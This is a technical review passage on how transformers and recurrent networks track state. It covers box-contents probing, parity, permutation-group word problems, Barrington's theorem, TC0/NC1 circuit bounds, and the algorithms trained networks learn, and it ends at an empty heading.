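Kim and Schuster (2023) devised a state-tracking task in ordinary language about objects in boxes. A text lists the contents of seven boxes, describes objects being put in, taken out or moved between boxes, and then stops mid-sentence, for example at "Box 1 contains the". If Box 1 held a peach, and then a watch was put in it and an apple was moved there from Box 0, the model should name all three. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in evaluations on this task,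 transformers could follow several changes, within limits, and training on code improved them significantly.

Tang and colleagues studied how the models do this, using three open models with 2, 13 and 70 billion parameters that answered immediately, without written reasoning. In the 13-billion model, Code Llama, they trained probes on the activations at the last word before the answer. For each of 100 objects, one probe predicted which box held it, if any. These probes were right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the text, where guessing gives about 12%. Another set of probes predicted only whether an object was in the box being asked about, and they were right nearly 90% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. So when it answers, the model represents the contents of the box being asked about but not of the others.

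If the model had applied the changes to that one box in order through its layers, probes should have found the box's earlier contents in earlier layers, but they did not. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant statements in parallel once the question makes clear which box matters.

The way a model handles removed objects shows how rough this tracking can be. When the text removes an object, the model attaches a kind of mark to the word for that object, which lowers the object's chances of appearing in the answer. The researchers confirmed this by erasing the mark from the activations, which made the removed objects reappear in the answers. The mark does not record which box the object was removed from. In the original task each object exists only once, so deleting it from the whole world gives the same answer as deleting it from its box. Tang and colleagues wrote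 300 texts for each of three situations in which the two deletions give different answers, and counted how often the model wrongly left the object out.

| Situation | Code Llama, 13 billion | Llama 3.1, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3, and the question is about Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, the text removes the one in Box 0, and the question is about Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
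| The text removes a peach from one box, later puts it in another, and asks about that one | 62% | 1% |

The hat example, unlike the pills example, is debatable because the instruction is impossible to carry out and a reader might assume it was a mistake. The peach example depends on the order of events, and the larger model almost always got it right, so it cannot be relying only on the mark. The study tested models from 2023 and 2024, not the strongest current ones.

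In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues changed single details in short dialogues, such as replacing the watermelons in the garage with oranges, and asked yes-or-no questions about who had put what where. GPT-3.5 answered 71% of the questions about the original dialogues correctly, but it got the original and every altered version right for only 43% of the dialogues. This could reflect poor tracking or a bias towards "no", since the model was right on 94% of the questions whose answer was no and 53% of those whose answer was yes.

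### Keeping a state up to date or reconstructing it late

The word "tracking" suggests that a model stores the current state and updates it after each change, but a model could instead store the changes and work out the state when it needs to. The evidence from boxes favours the second. The Othello and chess networks do represent the whole board, and their predictions depend on it, but they don't update it from one move to the next. At each new move, the transformer computes the board from all the moves before it, within its fixed number of layers.

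Much of the difference between tracking a whole board and tracking a single box probably comes from what the network has to predict. In a game transcript every token is a move, and whether it is legal can depend on any part of the board, so tracking the full board helps with every prediction. In the box texts nothing depends on the contents of the other boxes, and the question comes only at the end.

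The box task also makes reconstruction easy, because every instruction names its object. A model can locate the apple by looking up the last sentence that moves it, but an instruction to swap positions 1 and 3 does not name the cups. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models can avoid tracking changes in sequence because the objects are named. They contrast this with small transformers trained on permutations, which do combine updates from layer to layer (a later section describes the algorithms).

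Othello lies somewhere in between. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT also records which discs each move turned over. In principle, the network could use this record at a later move to recover a disc's colour by counting its flips, since only an odd or even number matters, as with the light switch. They suggest that the record may be part of how the network computes the board, but do not claim to have found such a counting step. Counting flips would not be enough on its own, because which discs a move turns over depends on the board at that time.

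Recurrent networks can't look back at earlier moves, so their hidden state has to hold whatever they will need later. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, compared a transformer with three linear RNNs on 10 million human chess games, using the tagging setup. After every move the network had to output the complete position, including castling rights and move counters, and a single mistake made the answer wrong. The linear RNNs did clearly better at about 3 and 8 million parameters. Networks of those sizes had only one and two layers, which gives a transformer very little depth for reconstructing the board, while even a one-layer RNN updates its state at every move.

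The gap closed as the networks grew. At about 18 million parameters and four layers, all four architectures got more than 99.8% of the positions in new human games exactly right. Walker and Lyons then tested them on games of random legal moves, cut to the same lengths as the human ones. Accuracy on the random games ranged from 92.5% to 98.1%, and at the largest size, about 40 million parameters, it was still only 96.6% to 99.0%. The rules of chess are the same in random games, so the networks must have been relying in part on what human positions usually look like. The taxi networks showed the same weakness when they were tested with detours, but the chess networks had it even though their training data gave the correct board after every move.

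Recurrence did not prevent a network from losing accuracy over long games. Gated DeltaNet, one of the linear RNNs, came second among the largest networks on the shortened random games, getting 98.7% of positions right. On full-length random games, which run longer than human ones, it came last with 61.2%. Small errors building up in the hidden state, of the kind Chung and colleagues analysed, would produce such a drop, but Walker and Lyons did not test for the cause.

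## Why did permutation composition become the standard test?

The chess networks relied partly on what positions in human games usually look like, so researchers who want to measure state tracking alone need updates without such patterns. They had such tasks before they settled on permutations. The best known is parity, the light-switch problem, in which a network reads a string of zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones is even.

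### Parity and its relatives

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, chose parity as the simplest regular language (a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise) that requires counting in cycles. Parity comes up in logic when evaluating nested negations, because the result depends only on whether their number is odd or even.

Hahn showed that a transformer with hard attention, in which each head reads only the position with the highest score, cannot compute parity at every input length unless its number of layers or heads grows with the input. To prove this, Hahn fixes a small share of the input bits, chosen to attract the first layer's heads, so that each head ignores all but a few of the bits that remain free. Doing the same for each later layer still leaves most of the bits free, but the output depends on at most a constant number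 of them, however long the input is. Flipping one of the other free bits changes the parity but not the output.

Real transformers use soft attention, a weighted average over all positions, and Hahn's results for that case need extra assumptions. The difference matters because averaging lets an attention head count. With equal weights, the average of a row of zeros and ones is the proportion of ones. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, found small trained transformers doing something like this on bracket matching. The attention output had a correlation of about 0.99 with the number of unclosed brackets divided by the length.

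Their transformers still failed on parity. They trained on strings of up to 50 symbols for most tasks, and counted a test string as correct only if the network was right at every position. The transformer got 68.7% of parity strings right at the training lengths and none at longer ones, while an LSTM got all of them right at both. The transformers failed on three of seven small regular languages that researchers often use as a benchmark, and all three involve counting in cycles.

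Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) ran the comparison on a larger scale in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, with 20,910 models across 15 tasks. They trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols, tested on lengths from 41 to 500, and reported the best of ten training runs.

| Task | Guessing | Transformer | Simple RNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50% | 52.0% | 100% | 100% |
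| Arithmetic with remainders, without brackets | 20% | 24.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Position on a cycle after a series of steps | 20% | 61.9% | 100% | 100% |

These tasks sharply separate recurrent networks from transformers, but they do not show why the two differ. Delétang and colleagues suspected the positional encodings, which take values on long inputs that the network never met in training. Bhattamishra and colleagues had some evidence that encodings matter a great deal. A transformer with an encoding that alternates between two values perfectly recognised strings with an even number of a's at longer lengths. With the same encoding, it scored zero when the number of a's had to be a multiple of four. A designer can therefore fix a transformer for one cycle length without learning much about state tracking.

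Parity is also too easy in principle, because a network can solve it by counting the ones, without holding any intermediate state. A better test would require more than counting, and finding one takes some algebra.

### Groups and word problems

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must change nothing, and each element must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 59, added so that they wrap around like minutes on a clock, form a group called Z60. The 120 rearrangements of five objects form the group S5. Each rearrangement takes either an even or an odd number of swaps, and the 60 that take an even number form a smaller group, A5. The six rearrangements of three objects form S3.

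Updates that erase information, such as the assignment `i = 3`, have no inverse. Sets of such updates form a monoid, which meets every condition for a group except inverses.

The word problem for a group or monoid is to compute the product of a sequence of its elements. Merrill and colleagues, following Liu and colleagues, treat all state tracking over finitely many states as a word problem, where the elements are the updates and the product is their combined effect. For the five cups, the product also gives the state, because exactly one rearrangement of A B C D E produces each order.

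### Two classes of circuits

Complexity theorists measure how well a computation can be parallelized by the depth of a circuit that performs it, which is the number of logic gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates at the same depth work at the same time. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for every input length $n$. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with $n$.

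Circuits in the class TC0 have a depth that stays constant as $n$ grows. Their gates can take any number of inputs, and they include threshold gates, which output 1 if at least $k$ of their inputs are 1. Parity belongs to TC0 because a constant-depth circuit can compute it. One layer of threshold gates checks whether there is at least one 1, at least two, at least three, and so on. The next gates check whether the count is exactly 1, exactly 3, exactly 5, and so on, and a final gate checks whether any of these holds.

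Circuits in the class NC1 have gates with at most two inputs, and their depth may grow in proportion to $\log n$. NC1 circuits can simulate every finite automaton by merging updates as an associative scan does. Barrington's doctoral thesis, *Bounded Width Branching Programs* (MIT, 1986), gives the construction. For an automaton with $w$ states, a table of $w^2$ bits records where an update sends each state. A circuit whose size depends only on $w$ merges two tables into one, and a tree of these circuits merges $n$ tables in about $\log_2 n$ levels.

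NC1 contains all of TC0, and complexity theorists believe that it is larger. This matters for transformers because they have a fixed number of layers, just as TC0 circuits have a fixed depth. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that transformers can solve only problems in TC0, under assumptions about numerical precision discussed in the next section. If some state-tracking task is as hard as any problem in NC1, and NC1 is larger than TC0, then no transformer can solve that task for inputs of every length in a single pass.

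### Why three objects are not enough

Tracking three cups, whose rearrangements form the group S3, reduces to counting even though the order of the moves matters. Let $x$ be the swap of positions 1 and 2, and let $r$ be the rotation that moves each cup one place to the right and the last cup to the front. Every rearrangement of three cups consists of some rotations and at most one $x$. Applying $x$ and then rotating right gives the same result as rotating left and then applying $x$. Every $x$ can therefore be moved to the end of the list of moves if each rotation reverses direction whenever an $x$ passes it.

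In the list $x, r, r, x, r$, the first two rotations each come after one swap, an odd number, so each counts as −1. The last comes after two swaps, so it counts as +1. The total is −1 and the two swaps cancel, which leaves one rotation to the left and turns A B C into B C A. Applying the updates one at a time gives the same result, going through B A C, C B A, A C B and C A B before reaching B C A.

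The shortcut takes two rounds of counting, however long the list is. The first round determines, for each position, whether the number of swaps before it is odd or even. The second computes the total rotation with a single sum, counting three rotations as none. Both rounds are in TC0.

This works because of a property called solvability. The commutator of two elements $s$ and $t$ is the product $s\,t\,s^{-1}t^{-1}$, which is the identity exactly when $s$ and $t$ commute. The commutators in a group, together with all their products, form either a smaller group or the same one. A group is solvable if repeating this step eventually leaves only the identity. For S3, the first step leaves the three rotations (counting the identity as one), and the second leaves only the identity because rotations commute. Barrington proved that the word problem of every solvable group reduces to rounds of counting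 remainders, where the number of rounds depends on the group and not on the length of the list.

S4, the group of permutations of four objects, is also solvable. S5 is the smallest symmetric group that is not. Its commutators generate A5, and the commutators of A5 generate A5 again, so repeating the process never reaches the trivial group.

### Barrington's theorem

Barrington proved that a machine whose memory holds only one of five symbols can decide whether most of its input bits are ones, using a program of polynomial length. The machine reads one input bit at a time and follows a list of instructions. Such a machine seems unable to count, and in 1983 Borodin and three colleagues had conjectured that any machine with a fixed amount of memory would need an exponentially long program for this task. Barrington's result also holds for every other problem in NC1.

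Each instruction reads one input bit and applies one rearrangement of five objects if the bit is 1 and another if it is 0. Barrington designs the program so that the combined rearrangement is the identity if the answer is "false" and a five-cycle if the answer is "true". A five-cycle moves all five objects around a single loop. For example, $s = (1\,2\,3\,4\,5)$ moves the object in position 1 to position 2, the object in 2 to 3, and so on, with the object in 5 going back to 1.

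The central step builds a logical AND from a commutator. Suppose one program produces $s$ if condition $a$ holds, another produces $t = (1\,3\,5\,4\,2)$ if condition $b$ holds, and each produces the identity otherwise. Running the first program, the second, the inverse of the first, and the inverse of the second, in that order, computes the AND of $a$ and $b$.

- If $a$ fails, only $t$ and $t^{-1}$ remain, and they cancel.
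- If $b$ fails, only $s$ and $s^{-1}$ remain, and they cancel.
- If both fail, nothing moves.
- If both hold, the result is $s\,t\,s^{-1}t^{-1}$.

The table follows each object through the last case, reading the product from left to right.

| Starts in | After $s$ | After $t$ | After $s^{-1}$ | After $t^{-1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
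| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Position 1 goes to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4, and 4 back to 1. The product is $(1\,3\,2\,5\,4)$, another five-cycle, so the combined program, like its parts, produces a five-cycle for "true" and the identity for "false".

To serve as an input to another AND in a larger calculation, this result must be $s$ or $t$ instead of $(1\,3\,2\,5\,4)$. Renumbering the five positions throughout the program turns any five-cycle into any other without adding instructions. Negation also adds no instructions. If a program ends in $\sigma$ for "true", building $\sigma^{-1}$ into its last instruction makes it end in the identity for "true" and in $\sigma^{-1}$ for "false". AND and NOT together give OR, so a program can simulate any circuit gate by gate.

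Each AND runs two programs twice each, so every level of the circuit multiplies the length by at most four. A circuit of depth $d$ becomes a program of at most $4^d$ instructions. In NC1 the depth is some constant $c$ times $\log_2 n$, so the program has at most $4^{c \log_2 n} = n^{2c}$ instructions, which is polynomial in $n$.

In S3 the construction fails when it has to combine two compound results. Every commutator in S3 is a rotation, and the commutator of two rotations is the identity, so the output no longer depends on the inputs. A program can still add one condition at a time by pairing a rotation with a swap, but each addition doubles its length. Barrington proved that a program over S3 that gives one fixed rearrangement for "true" and another for "false" must have length proportional to $2^n$ to compute the AND of $n$ bits. For 32 bits that is on the order of four billion instructions,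 compared with $4^5 = 1{,}024$ in S5.

Once the input bits are known, the program is a list of permutations, and composing them gives the answer. Any method that solves the S5 word problem can therefore solve every problem in NC1, after a very simple translation. The word problem is itself in NC1, because a finite automaton can solve it, so it is NC1-complete. Barrington extended the proof to every non-solvable group, using longer programs.

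Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, call permutation composition a natural model for state tracking in general because NC1 includes every finite automaton. That is fair for worst-case difficulty but needs care in practice, because translating an automaton into permutations can produce an enormous sequence. A tree that merges 128 flips of a light switch has seven levels, each two gates deep, so Barrington's construction turns it into as many as $4^{14}$, or about 268 million, rearrangements. One swap of two cups per flip would also track the switch. Barrington's theorem also doesn't imply that a network that has learned S5 will do well on another automaton without learning that one too.

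### From cups to chess

Merrill and colleagues showed that chess moves can encode S5, the group of permutations of five items. They put a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8, and encode each swap of two of these pieces as a fixed series of moves. A white piece moves back and forth to use up White's turns.

| Black's move | White's move | Piece from a8 is on | Piece from c8 is on |
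|---|---|---|---|
| a8 to a7 | a1 to b1 | a7 | c8 |
| c8 to c6 | b1 to a1 | a7 | c6 |
| a7 to c7 | a1 to b1 | c7 | c6 |
| c6 to a6 | b1 to a1 | c7 | a6 |
| c7 to c8 | a1 to b1 | c8 | a6 |
| a6 to a8 | b1 to a1 | c8 | a8 |

Rooks and queens both move in straight lines, so these twelve moves are legal whichever of the five pieces stand on the two squares. The text of the moves is also the same in every case, so it gives no hint about which piece is moving. Any rearrangement is a series of swaps, and any list of rearrangements becomes a list of chess moves. The rook ends on a8 exactly when the first object ends where it began. A network that could always report the final board could thus solve the S5 word problem. (The encoding ignores the rule that repeated positions lead to a draw.)

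Following one of the five objects is as hard as following all five. Barrington's programs end either in the identity, which leaves every object in place, or in a five-cycle, which moves every object, so checking any one object is enough to tell the two apart.

The proof depends on writing the moves in the start-and-destination notation of Toshniwal and colleagues. Standard chess notation names the type of piece and the destination, as in Ra7 or Qc6, and Merrill and colleagues note that this may make the tracking easier. In their own construction it clearly would, since Black has only one rook and its last recorded move gives its square. In ordinary games the gain is less certain, because standard notation usually leaves out the starting square, and a reader who sees a knight move has to work out which knight could have made it.

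Following a story can also require tracking permutations. In an example from Merrill and colleagues, Alice, Bob, Carl, Dan and Emma each hold a coin, and every coin except Carl's is a dime. Pairs of people then trade coins. The sentences describing the trades name the people but not the coins, so finding the odd coin is an S5 problem. Merrill and colleagues state that Kim and Schuster's version of the boxes task is not NC1-complete, but they don't explain why. The likely reason is that a model can locate an object by looking up the last sentence that names it.

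The task becomes easier when the text pairs an object with its new place. Naming the objects alone does not help. An instruction to exchange cup A with cup C, wherever they are, gives no positions, and a list of such instructions is the S5 word problem with the order of multiplication reversed. Changing a few words can thus turn a task that requires composing every update into one that requires a lookup, so a benchmark that appears to measure state tracking may measure recall.

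### What the hardness result assumes

Hardness in this sense is a property of the task across all sequence lengths. For any fixed length, a transformer with enough layers could in theory combine the updates in pairs, so the theorem does not explain why a network fails at 100 updates.

The limit on transformers also rests on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. If they were equal, constant-depth circuits could solve the S5 word problem, and the argument against transformers would fail. Merrill and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0. No such proof seems to have appeared since, although AI systems settled several old questions about computation in 2026. One was the separation of the classes VP and VNP, for which Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs on the same day in November (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine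 in my kitchen*). That result concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers, and it does not decide whether TC0 equals NC1.

### Sixty elements each

S5 became popular partly because theory shows it is a hard test and partly because it is convenient. A short program can generate any number of sequences of any length, with exact answers. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) add that group tasks let researchers vary the length and the number of states separately, without interference from language understanding or quirks of a data set. They used S5 alongside addition with remainders, where they could set the number of states anywhere from 2 to 100, and the tasks took little enough compute for more than 200,000 training runs.

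Random sequences are good test material for a mathematical reason as well. Take any three rearrangements $g_1, g_2, g_3$ and three random ones $r_1, r_2, r_3$. The product

$$(g_1 r_1)(r_1^{-1} g_2 r_2)(r_2^{-1} g_3 r_3)$$

equals $g_1 g_2 g_3 r_3$, and undoing $r_3$ gives the original answer. Each bracket is a uniformly random element of the group, whatever the three originals were. A method that is right on nearly all random sequences can therefore handle any contrived one, by disguising it in several ways and taking the most common answer. A network cannot score well on random S5 sequences by being good only at the easy ones, because there are no easy ones to speak of.

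In their own experiments, Merrill and colleagues replaced S5 with A5, the smallest non-solvable group. This also removes a shortcut available in S5, where a network can rule out 60 of the 120 possible answers just by tracking whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Every permutation in A5 is even, so tracking this doesn't narrow down the answer.

They then compared A5 with two other groups of 60 elements. In Z60, order does not matter. A4 × Z5 pairs the 12 even rearrangements of four objects with a counter that cycles through five values, so order matters, but the group is solvable. All three tasks have the same number of input symbols and states, and the same chance of guessing correctly at random. The researchers also put all 3,600 products of two elements into the training data for each group, so every network saw the complete multiplication table and only had to learn to apply it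 repeatedly.

Because A5 and A4 × Z5 are the same size, size cannot explain a difference in how well a network handles them. A network that handles A4 × Z5 at every length but fails on A5 matches the algebraic prediction. The transformers that Merrill and colleagues trained, however, needed more layers for longer sequences on both groups, and the gap between TC0 and NC1 cannot explain this for A4 × Z5. They suggest that transformers may be unable to express everything in TC0, or that a constant-depth solution may exist but be hard to find through training.

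## How far can a transformer track state without writing anything down?

A transformer that answers directly runs its input through the same number of layers whether the list of updates has ten entries or ten thousand. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022; journal version 2023) proved the bound mentioned in the previous section, that such a network can solve only problems in TC0. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no such network can compose permutations of five objects correctly at every length. At the lengths people usually test, though, transformers can do much better than the theorem might suggest, and many of their failures have other causes.

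### Why a fixed number of layers is a limit

Merrill and Sabharwal convert the network into a circuit, one layer at a time. They assume that the vector at each position takes up at most $c \log_2 n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $c$ is a constant. Such a vector has at most $2^{c \log_2 n} = n^c$ possible values, so a polynomial-size circuit can contain a lookup table for any function of one or two of these vectors. Reading the table takes three levels of gates: NOT gates, AND gates that each recognise one row, and OR gates that assemble the output. Tables like this can compute the match score between two positions, the product of a value and its weight, and the feed-forward network, whatever their parameters are.

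Only the sums in attention involve all $n$ positions at once. Threshold gates can add $n$ short numbers, with rounding, in a constant number of levels, written $d_\oplus$. Each layer needs three table readings and two sums, and the initial encoding of the tokens needs one more reading, so a transformer with $d$ layers becomes a circuit of depth

$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,d.$$

The length $n$ does not appear in this formula, which is why the circuit has constant depth.

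The assumption about bits is reasonable for long inputs. A vector of $c \log_2 n$ bits can point to any position in the text but can't hold the whole text. (Earlier researchers proved that transformers with unlimited precision can simulate any computer program, but no real network has unlimited precision.) For short inputs, however, the theorem rules nothing out. A vector of 512 numbers with 16 bits each has 8,192 bits. There are about $2^{7{,}073}$ different lists of 1,024 rearrangements of five objects, so one such vector could store any one of them. The bound only starts to matter when the text is much longer than any one vector can hold. It also covers only a single pass, so it doesn't apply to a model that can read back its own output.

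Adding layers helps, but making the network wider doesn't get around the limit. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) extends the proof to networks whose width grows polynomially with the length of the input.

### Eight permutations in three layers

Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton on $n$ updates with a number of layers proportional to $\log n$. They use the associative scan from the first section, which merges neighbouring updates in pairs, and a transformer can do this at every position at the same time. The table shows which updates each position has combined.

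| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| After round one | 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8 |
| After round two | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–5 | 3–6 | 4–7 | 5–8 |
| After round three | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–5 | 1–6 | 1–7 | 1–8 |

In round one, each position reads the position just before it. In round two it reads two places back, and in round three, four places back. At the end, every position has the combined effect of all the updates up to that point in the sequence, which gives the order of the cups.

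Both parts of a transformer layer suit this job. Attention looks up one vector at a known distance, and the feed-forward network multiplies two permutations, which for five objects requires storing only 120 × 120 = 14,400 products. After round two, with one round left, only positions 1 to 4 hold a state. Position 8 holds the combined effect of updates 5 to 8 on the cups, wherever the cups were after update 4.

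A realistic transformer may need several layers for each round. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 construction uses $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers. That is enough for 64 updates with 32 layers and for 262,144 with 80. (They quote 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding up in their own formula.)

Liu and colleagues' construction also needed different parameters for each length. Merrill and Sabharwal removed this requirement by running a block of eight layers $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ times on an input of length $n$, followed by nine final layers. For any regular language, this network recognises inputs of every length with one set of parameters. Ordinary transformer layers can therefore track state at any length, provided the network applies more of them to longer inputs.

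### Counting instead of merging

For solvable groups, the number of layers doesn't have to grow. The previous section reduced the permutations of three cups to two rounds of counting, first the swaps and then the rotations, which change sign after an odd number of swaps. A transformer can do each round in one layer, because attention with equal weights gives an average, and an average multiplied by the position is a sum. Here is the same list of moves as before, where $x$ swaps the first two cups and $r$ rotates all three to the right:

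| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | $x$ | $r$ | $r$ | $x$ | $r$ |
| Layer one: share of swaps so far | 1/1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/4 | 2/5 |
| Number of swaps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Signed rotation | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Layer two: average rotation so far | 0 | −1/2 | −2/3 | −2/4 | −1/5 |
| Total rotation | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Order of the cups | B A C | C B A | A C B | C A B | B C A |

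At position 3, for example, the total of −2 is the same as one rotation to the right, which turns A B C into C A B. The number of swaps is odd, so one swap remains, and the result is A C B.

Liu and colleagues extend this to every solvable automaton using the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, a 1965 result about breaking automata into simple parts. For solvable automata, the parts are counters that wrap around and memory units that return the last value written. The number of layers needed depends on the number of states but not on the length of the input. A memory unit is a plain lookup, so a transformer can fairly easily handle updates that erase information, like the assignment `i = 3`.

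The weak point is the step from a count to a remainder. An ordinary feed-forward network has no built-in remainder function, and in Liu and colleagues' construction it needs more neurons for each additional count it must handle. In effect, it memorises that 37 is odd and 38 is even, and their trained networks behaved as if they did this. When the networks were trained on parity using lists in which half the inputs were ones, their accuracy fell as the share of ones in the test lists moved away from half, and was worst for counts that had been rare in training. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer lists. An LSTM trained on the same task stayed at 100% in both tests.

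### What trained networks do

Liu and colleagues also tested how many layers a transformer needs in practice. They trained GPT-2-style networks with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using the tagging setup and random lists of 100 updates. The table gives the fewest layers at which the best of 20 training runs got at least 99% of positions right.

| Group | Solvable | Layers needed | Median run at that depth |
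|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetries of a square | Yes | 3 | 99.7% |
| S3 | Yes | 5 | 81.3% |
| A4 | Yes | 10 | 74.1% |
| S4 | Yes | 13 | 91.0% |
| A5 | No | 7 | 77.2% |
| S5 | No | 13 | 91.2% |

A scan that merges in pairs needs seven rounds for 100 updates, so the three-layer network for the symmetries of a square can't have worked that way. It probably counted instead, though Liu and colleagues did not try to distinguish the two methods. The other results do not follow the theory. A4 took more layers than A5, even though A4 is solvable and is a subgroup of A5. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger groups may be easier in one respect, because each correct answer in the training data carries more information.

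Finding out which method a network uses requires looking inside it. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li and colleagues generated a million distinct lists of 100 permutations of three objects and another million for five objects, and set aside a tenth of them for analysis. They trained models from two open families, Pythia and GPT-2, to output the state after every update. Most of their results come from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters that had already been trained on ordinary text.

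Li and colleagues used linear probes to read the state, or just its parity (whether reaching it takes an odd or even number of swaps), from the activations at each layer. They also used activation patching. They took a list of permutations and a copy that differed only in its first permutation, so that the correct final states differed. They ran the model on the altered copy, but at one layer they replaced the activations at the first few positions with those from the original list. Then they measured how far the answer moved back towards the original one. This shows how many positions they had to restore at each layer to recover the original answer.

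Before looking at any results, they worked out what four possible methods would produce.

| Method | Probe for the state | Probe for parity | Stretch to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update per layer | Improves by equal steps | Improves with the state, if at all | Grows by one position per layer |
| Constant-depth counting | Perfect from a fixed layer on | Perfect from a fixed layer on | Becomes the whole list at a fixed layer |
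| Associative scan | Covers twice as many positions at each layer | Improves with the state, if at all | Doubles at each layer |
| Parity first, then a scan | Covers twice as many positions at each layer | Perfect from an early layer on | Doubles if the two lists have the same parity, otherwise becomes the whole list early |

The trained models consistently matched either the associative scan or the parity method. Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step updating. They also found no constant-depth counting of the whole state, even for three objects, where two layers would be enough in principle. They caution that a model using a given method must match that method's pattern in the table, but a match does not prove that the model uses the method.

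The models that computed parity first had attention heads in their early layers that looked mainly at odd permutations. In the clearest case, one head gave odd permutations significantly more weight than even ones at 90% of the list lengths tested. No head in the scan models did so at more than 6% of lengths. With three objects, knowing the parity leaves three of the six orders possible, and probes at that stage gave the correct one a probability of about one third. Later layers used a scan to narrow down these three orders.

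Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the length of their training lists, and then their accuracy dropped steeply. The scan models began to get the state and its parity wrong at the same length. The parity models generally began to get the state wrong at shorter lengths than the scan models did, but they still got its parity right on somewhat longer lists. In a further experiment with GPT-2, the training lists grew in stages. After training on lists of up to 25 permutations, the scan models were accurate on lists of 50 and the parity models were not.

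The method a model learned depended mainly on its architecture and starting parameters, and very little on its size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the scan and the parity method, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models usually learned the scan if they had been pretrained on text and the parity method if they started from random parameters.

Li and colleagues could also influence which method a model learned by changing what it was trained on first. Models first trained to predict the next symbol in documents of S3 elements, where each document favoured some elements over others, always went on to learn the scan. Training first on parity alone led to the parity method, even in Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the scan. Training on random symbols made no difference. Models that used the parity method learned parity for all 100 positions before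 they learned the states, so learning an easy partial answer early in training seems to lead to a solution that works less well on longer lists.

### When a network tracks only part of the state

Some transformers never get beyond a partial answer. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) describes four-layer transformers of about 3 million parameters, trained on lists of 100 random group elements in the tagging setup. They were exact for the first few updates, then their accuracy settled at a level that depended on the group.

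In A4, the group of 12 even rearrangements of four objects, the orders fall into three classes of four, called cosets. Two orders are in the same coset if swapping two separate pairs of objects turns one into the other, so A B C D is in a coset with B A D C, C D A B and D C B A. From position 17 to position 100, the network's answer was in the correct coset 99.96% of the time and was the correct order 24.98% of the time. This is what you would get from knowing the coset and picking one of its four orders at random.

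A method can find the class without knowing the order of the updates. Each rearrangement in A4 adds 0, 1 or 2 to a running total, and the total modulo 3 gives the class. The paper includes a proof that, for long random lists, a method that ignores order can do no better than finding the class. The best accuracy such a method can reach approaches $1/f$, where $f$ is the number of states in a class. The measured accuracies are close to this value.

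| Group | States in a class | Predicted accuracy once the class is right | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 3 | 33.3% | 33.3–33.4% |
| A4 | 4 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| S4 | 12 | 8.3% | 8.3–8.4% |
| S5 | 60 | 1.7% | 1.7% |

In A5, all 60 states fall into a single class, so a method that ignores order cannot narrow down the state, and the transformers did no better than chance. Shuffling the earlier updates also changed the networks' predictions very little. Much longer training did not solve the problem. After five million training steps on S4, one network tracked the state exactly for only nine updates. Beyond that, it identified the right class 99.67% of the time, but the right state within that class only about one time in twelve.

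Two kinds of classical recurrent network, LSTMs and GRUs, went through a different partial stage. On A5, all six networks in the successful training settings first learned where two of the five cups were, but not the other three. Those three cups have only three possible even arrangements, so accuracy was near one third. All six later tracked the state almost exactly, although one then lost this ability.

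This stage makes sense for a network that applies updates one at a time, because a cup's position and the next swap determine its new position. But it doesn't help with merging. Suppose you know where the first fifty updates take the cup in position 1, and where the next fifty take whatever cup is in position 1. You can combine these facts only if the first fifty updates leave the cup in position 1.

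In A5, no partial summary can be merged this way, so a transformer that merges has to get the complete rearrangement right, while a recurrent network can improve in stages. This may be one reason shallow transformers have trouble learning A5. The paper presents the difference as an observation, not a proven restriction, and reports that one transformer, modified to feed earlier activations back in, did go through such a stage on S4.

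### Learning each length separately

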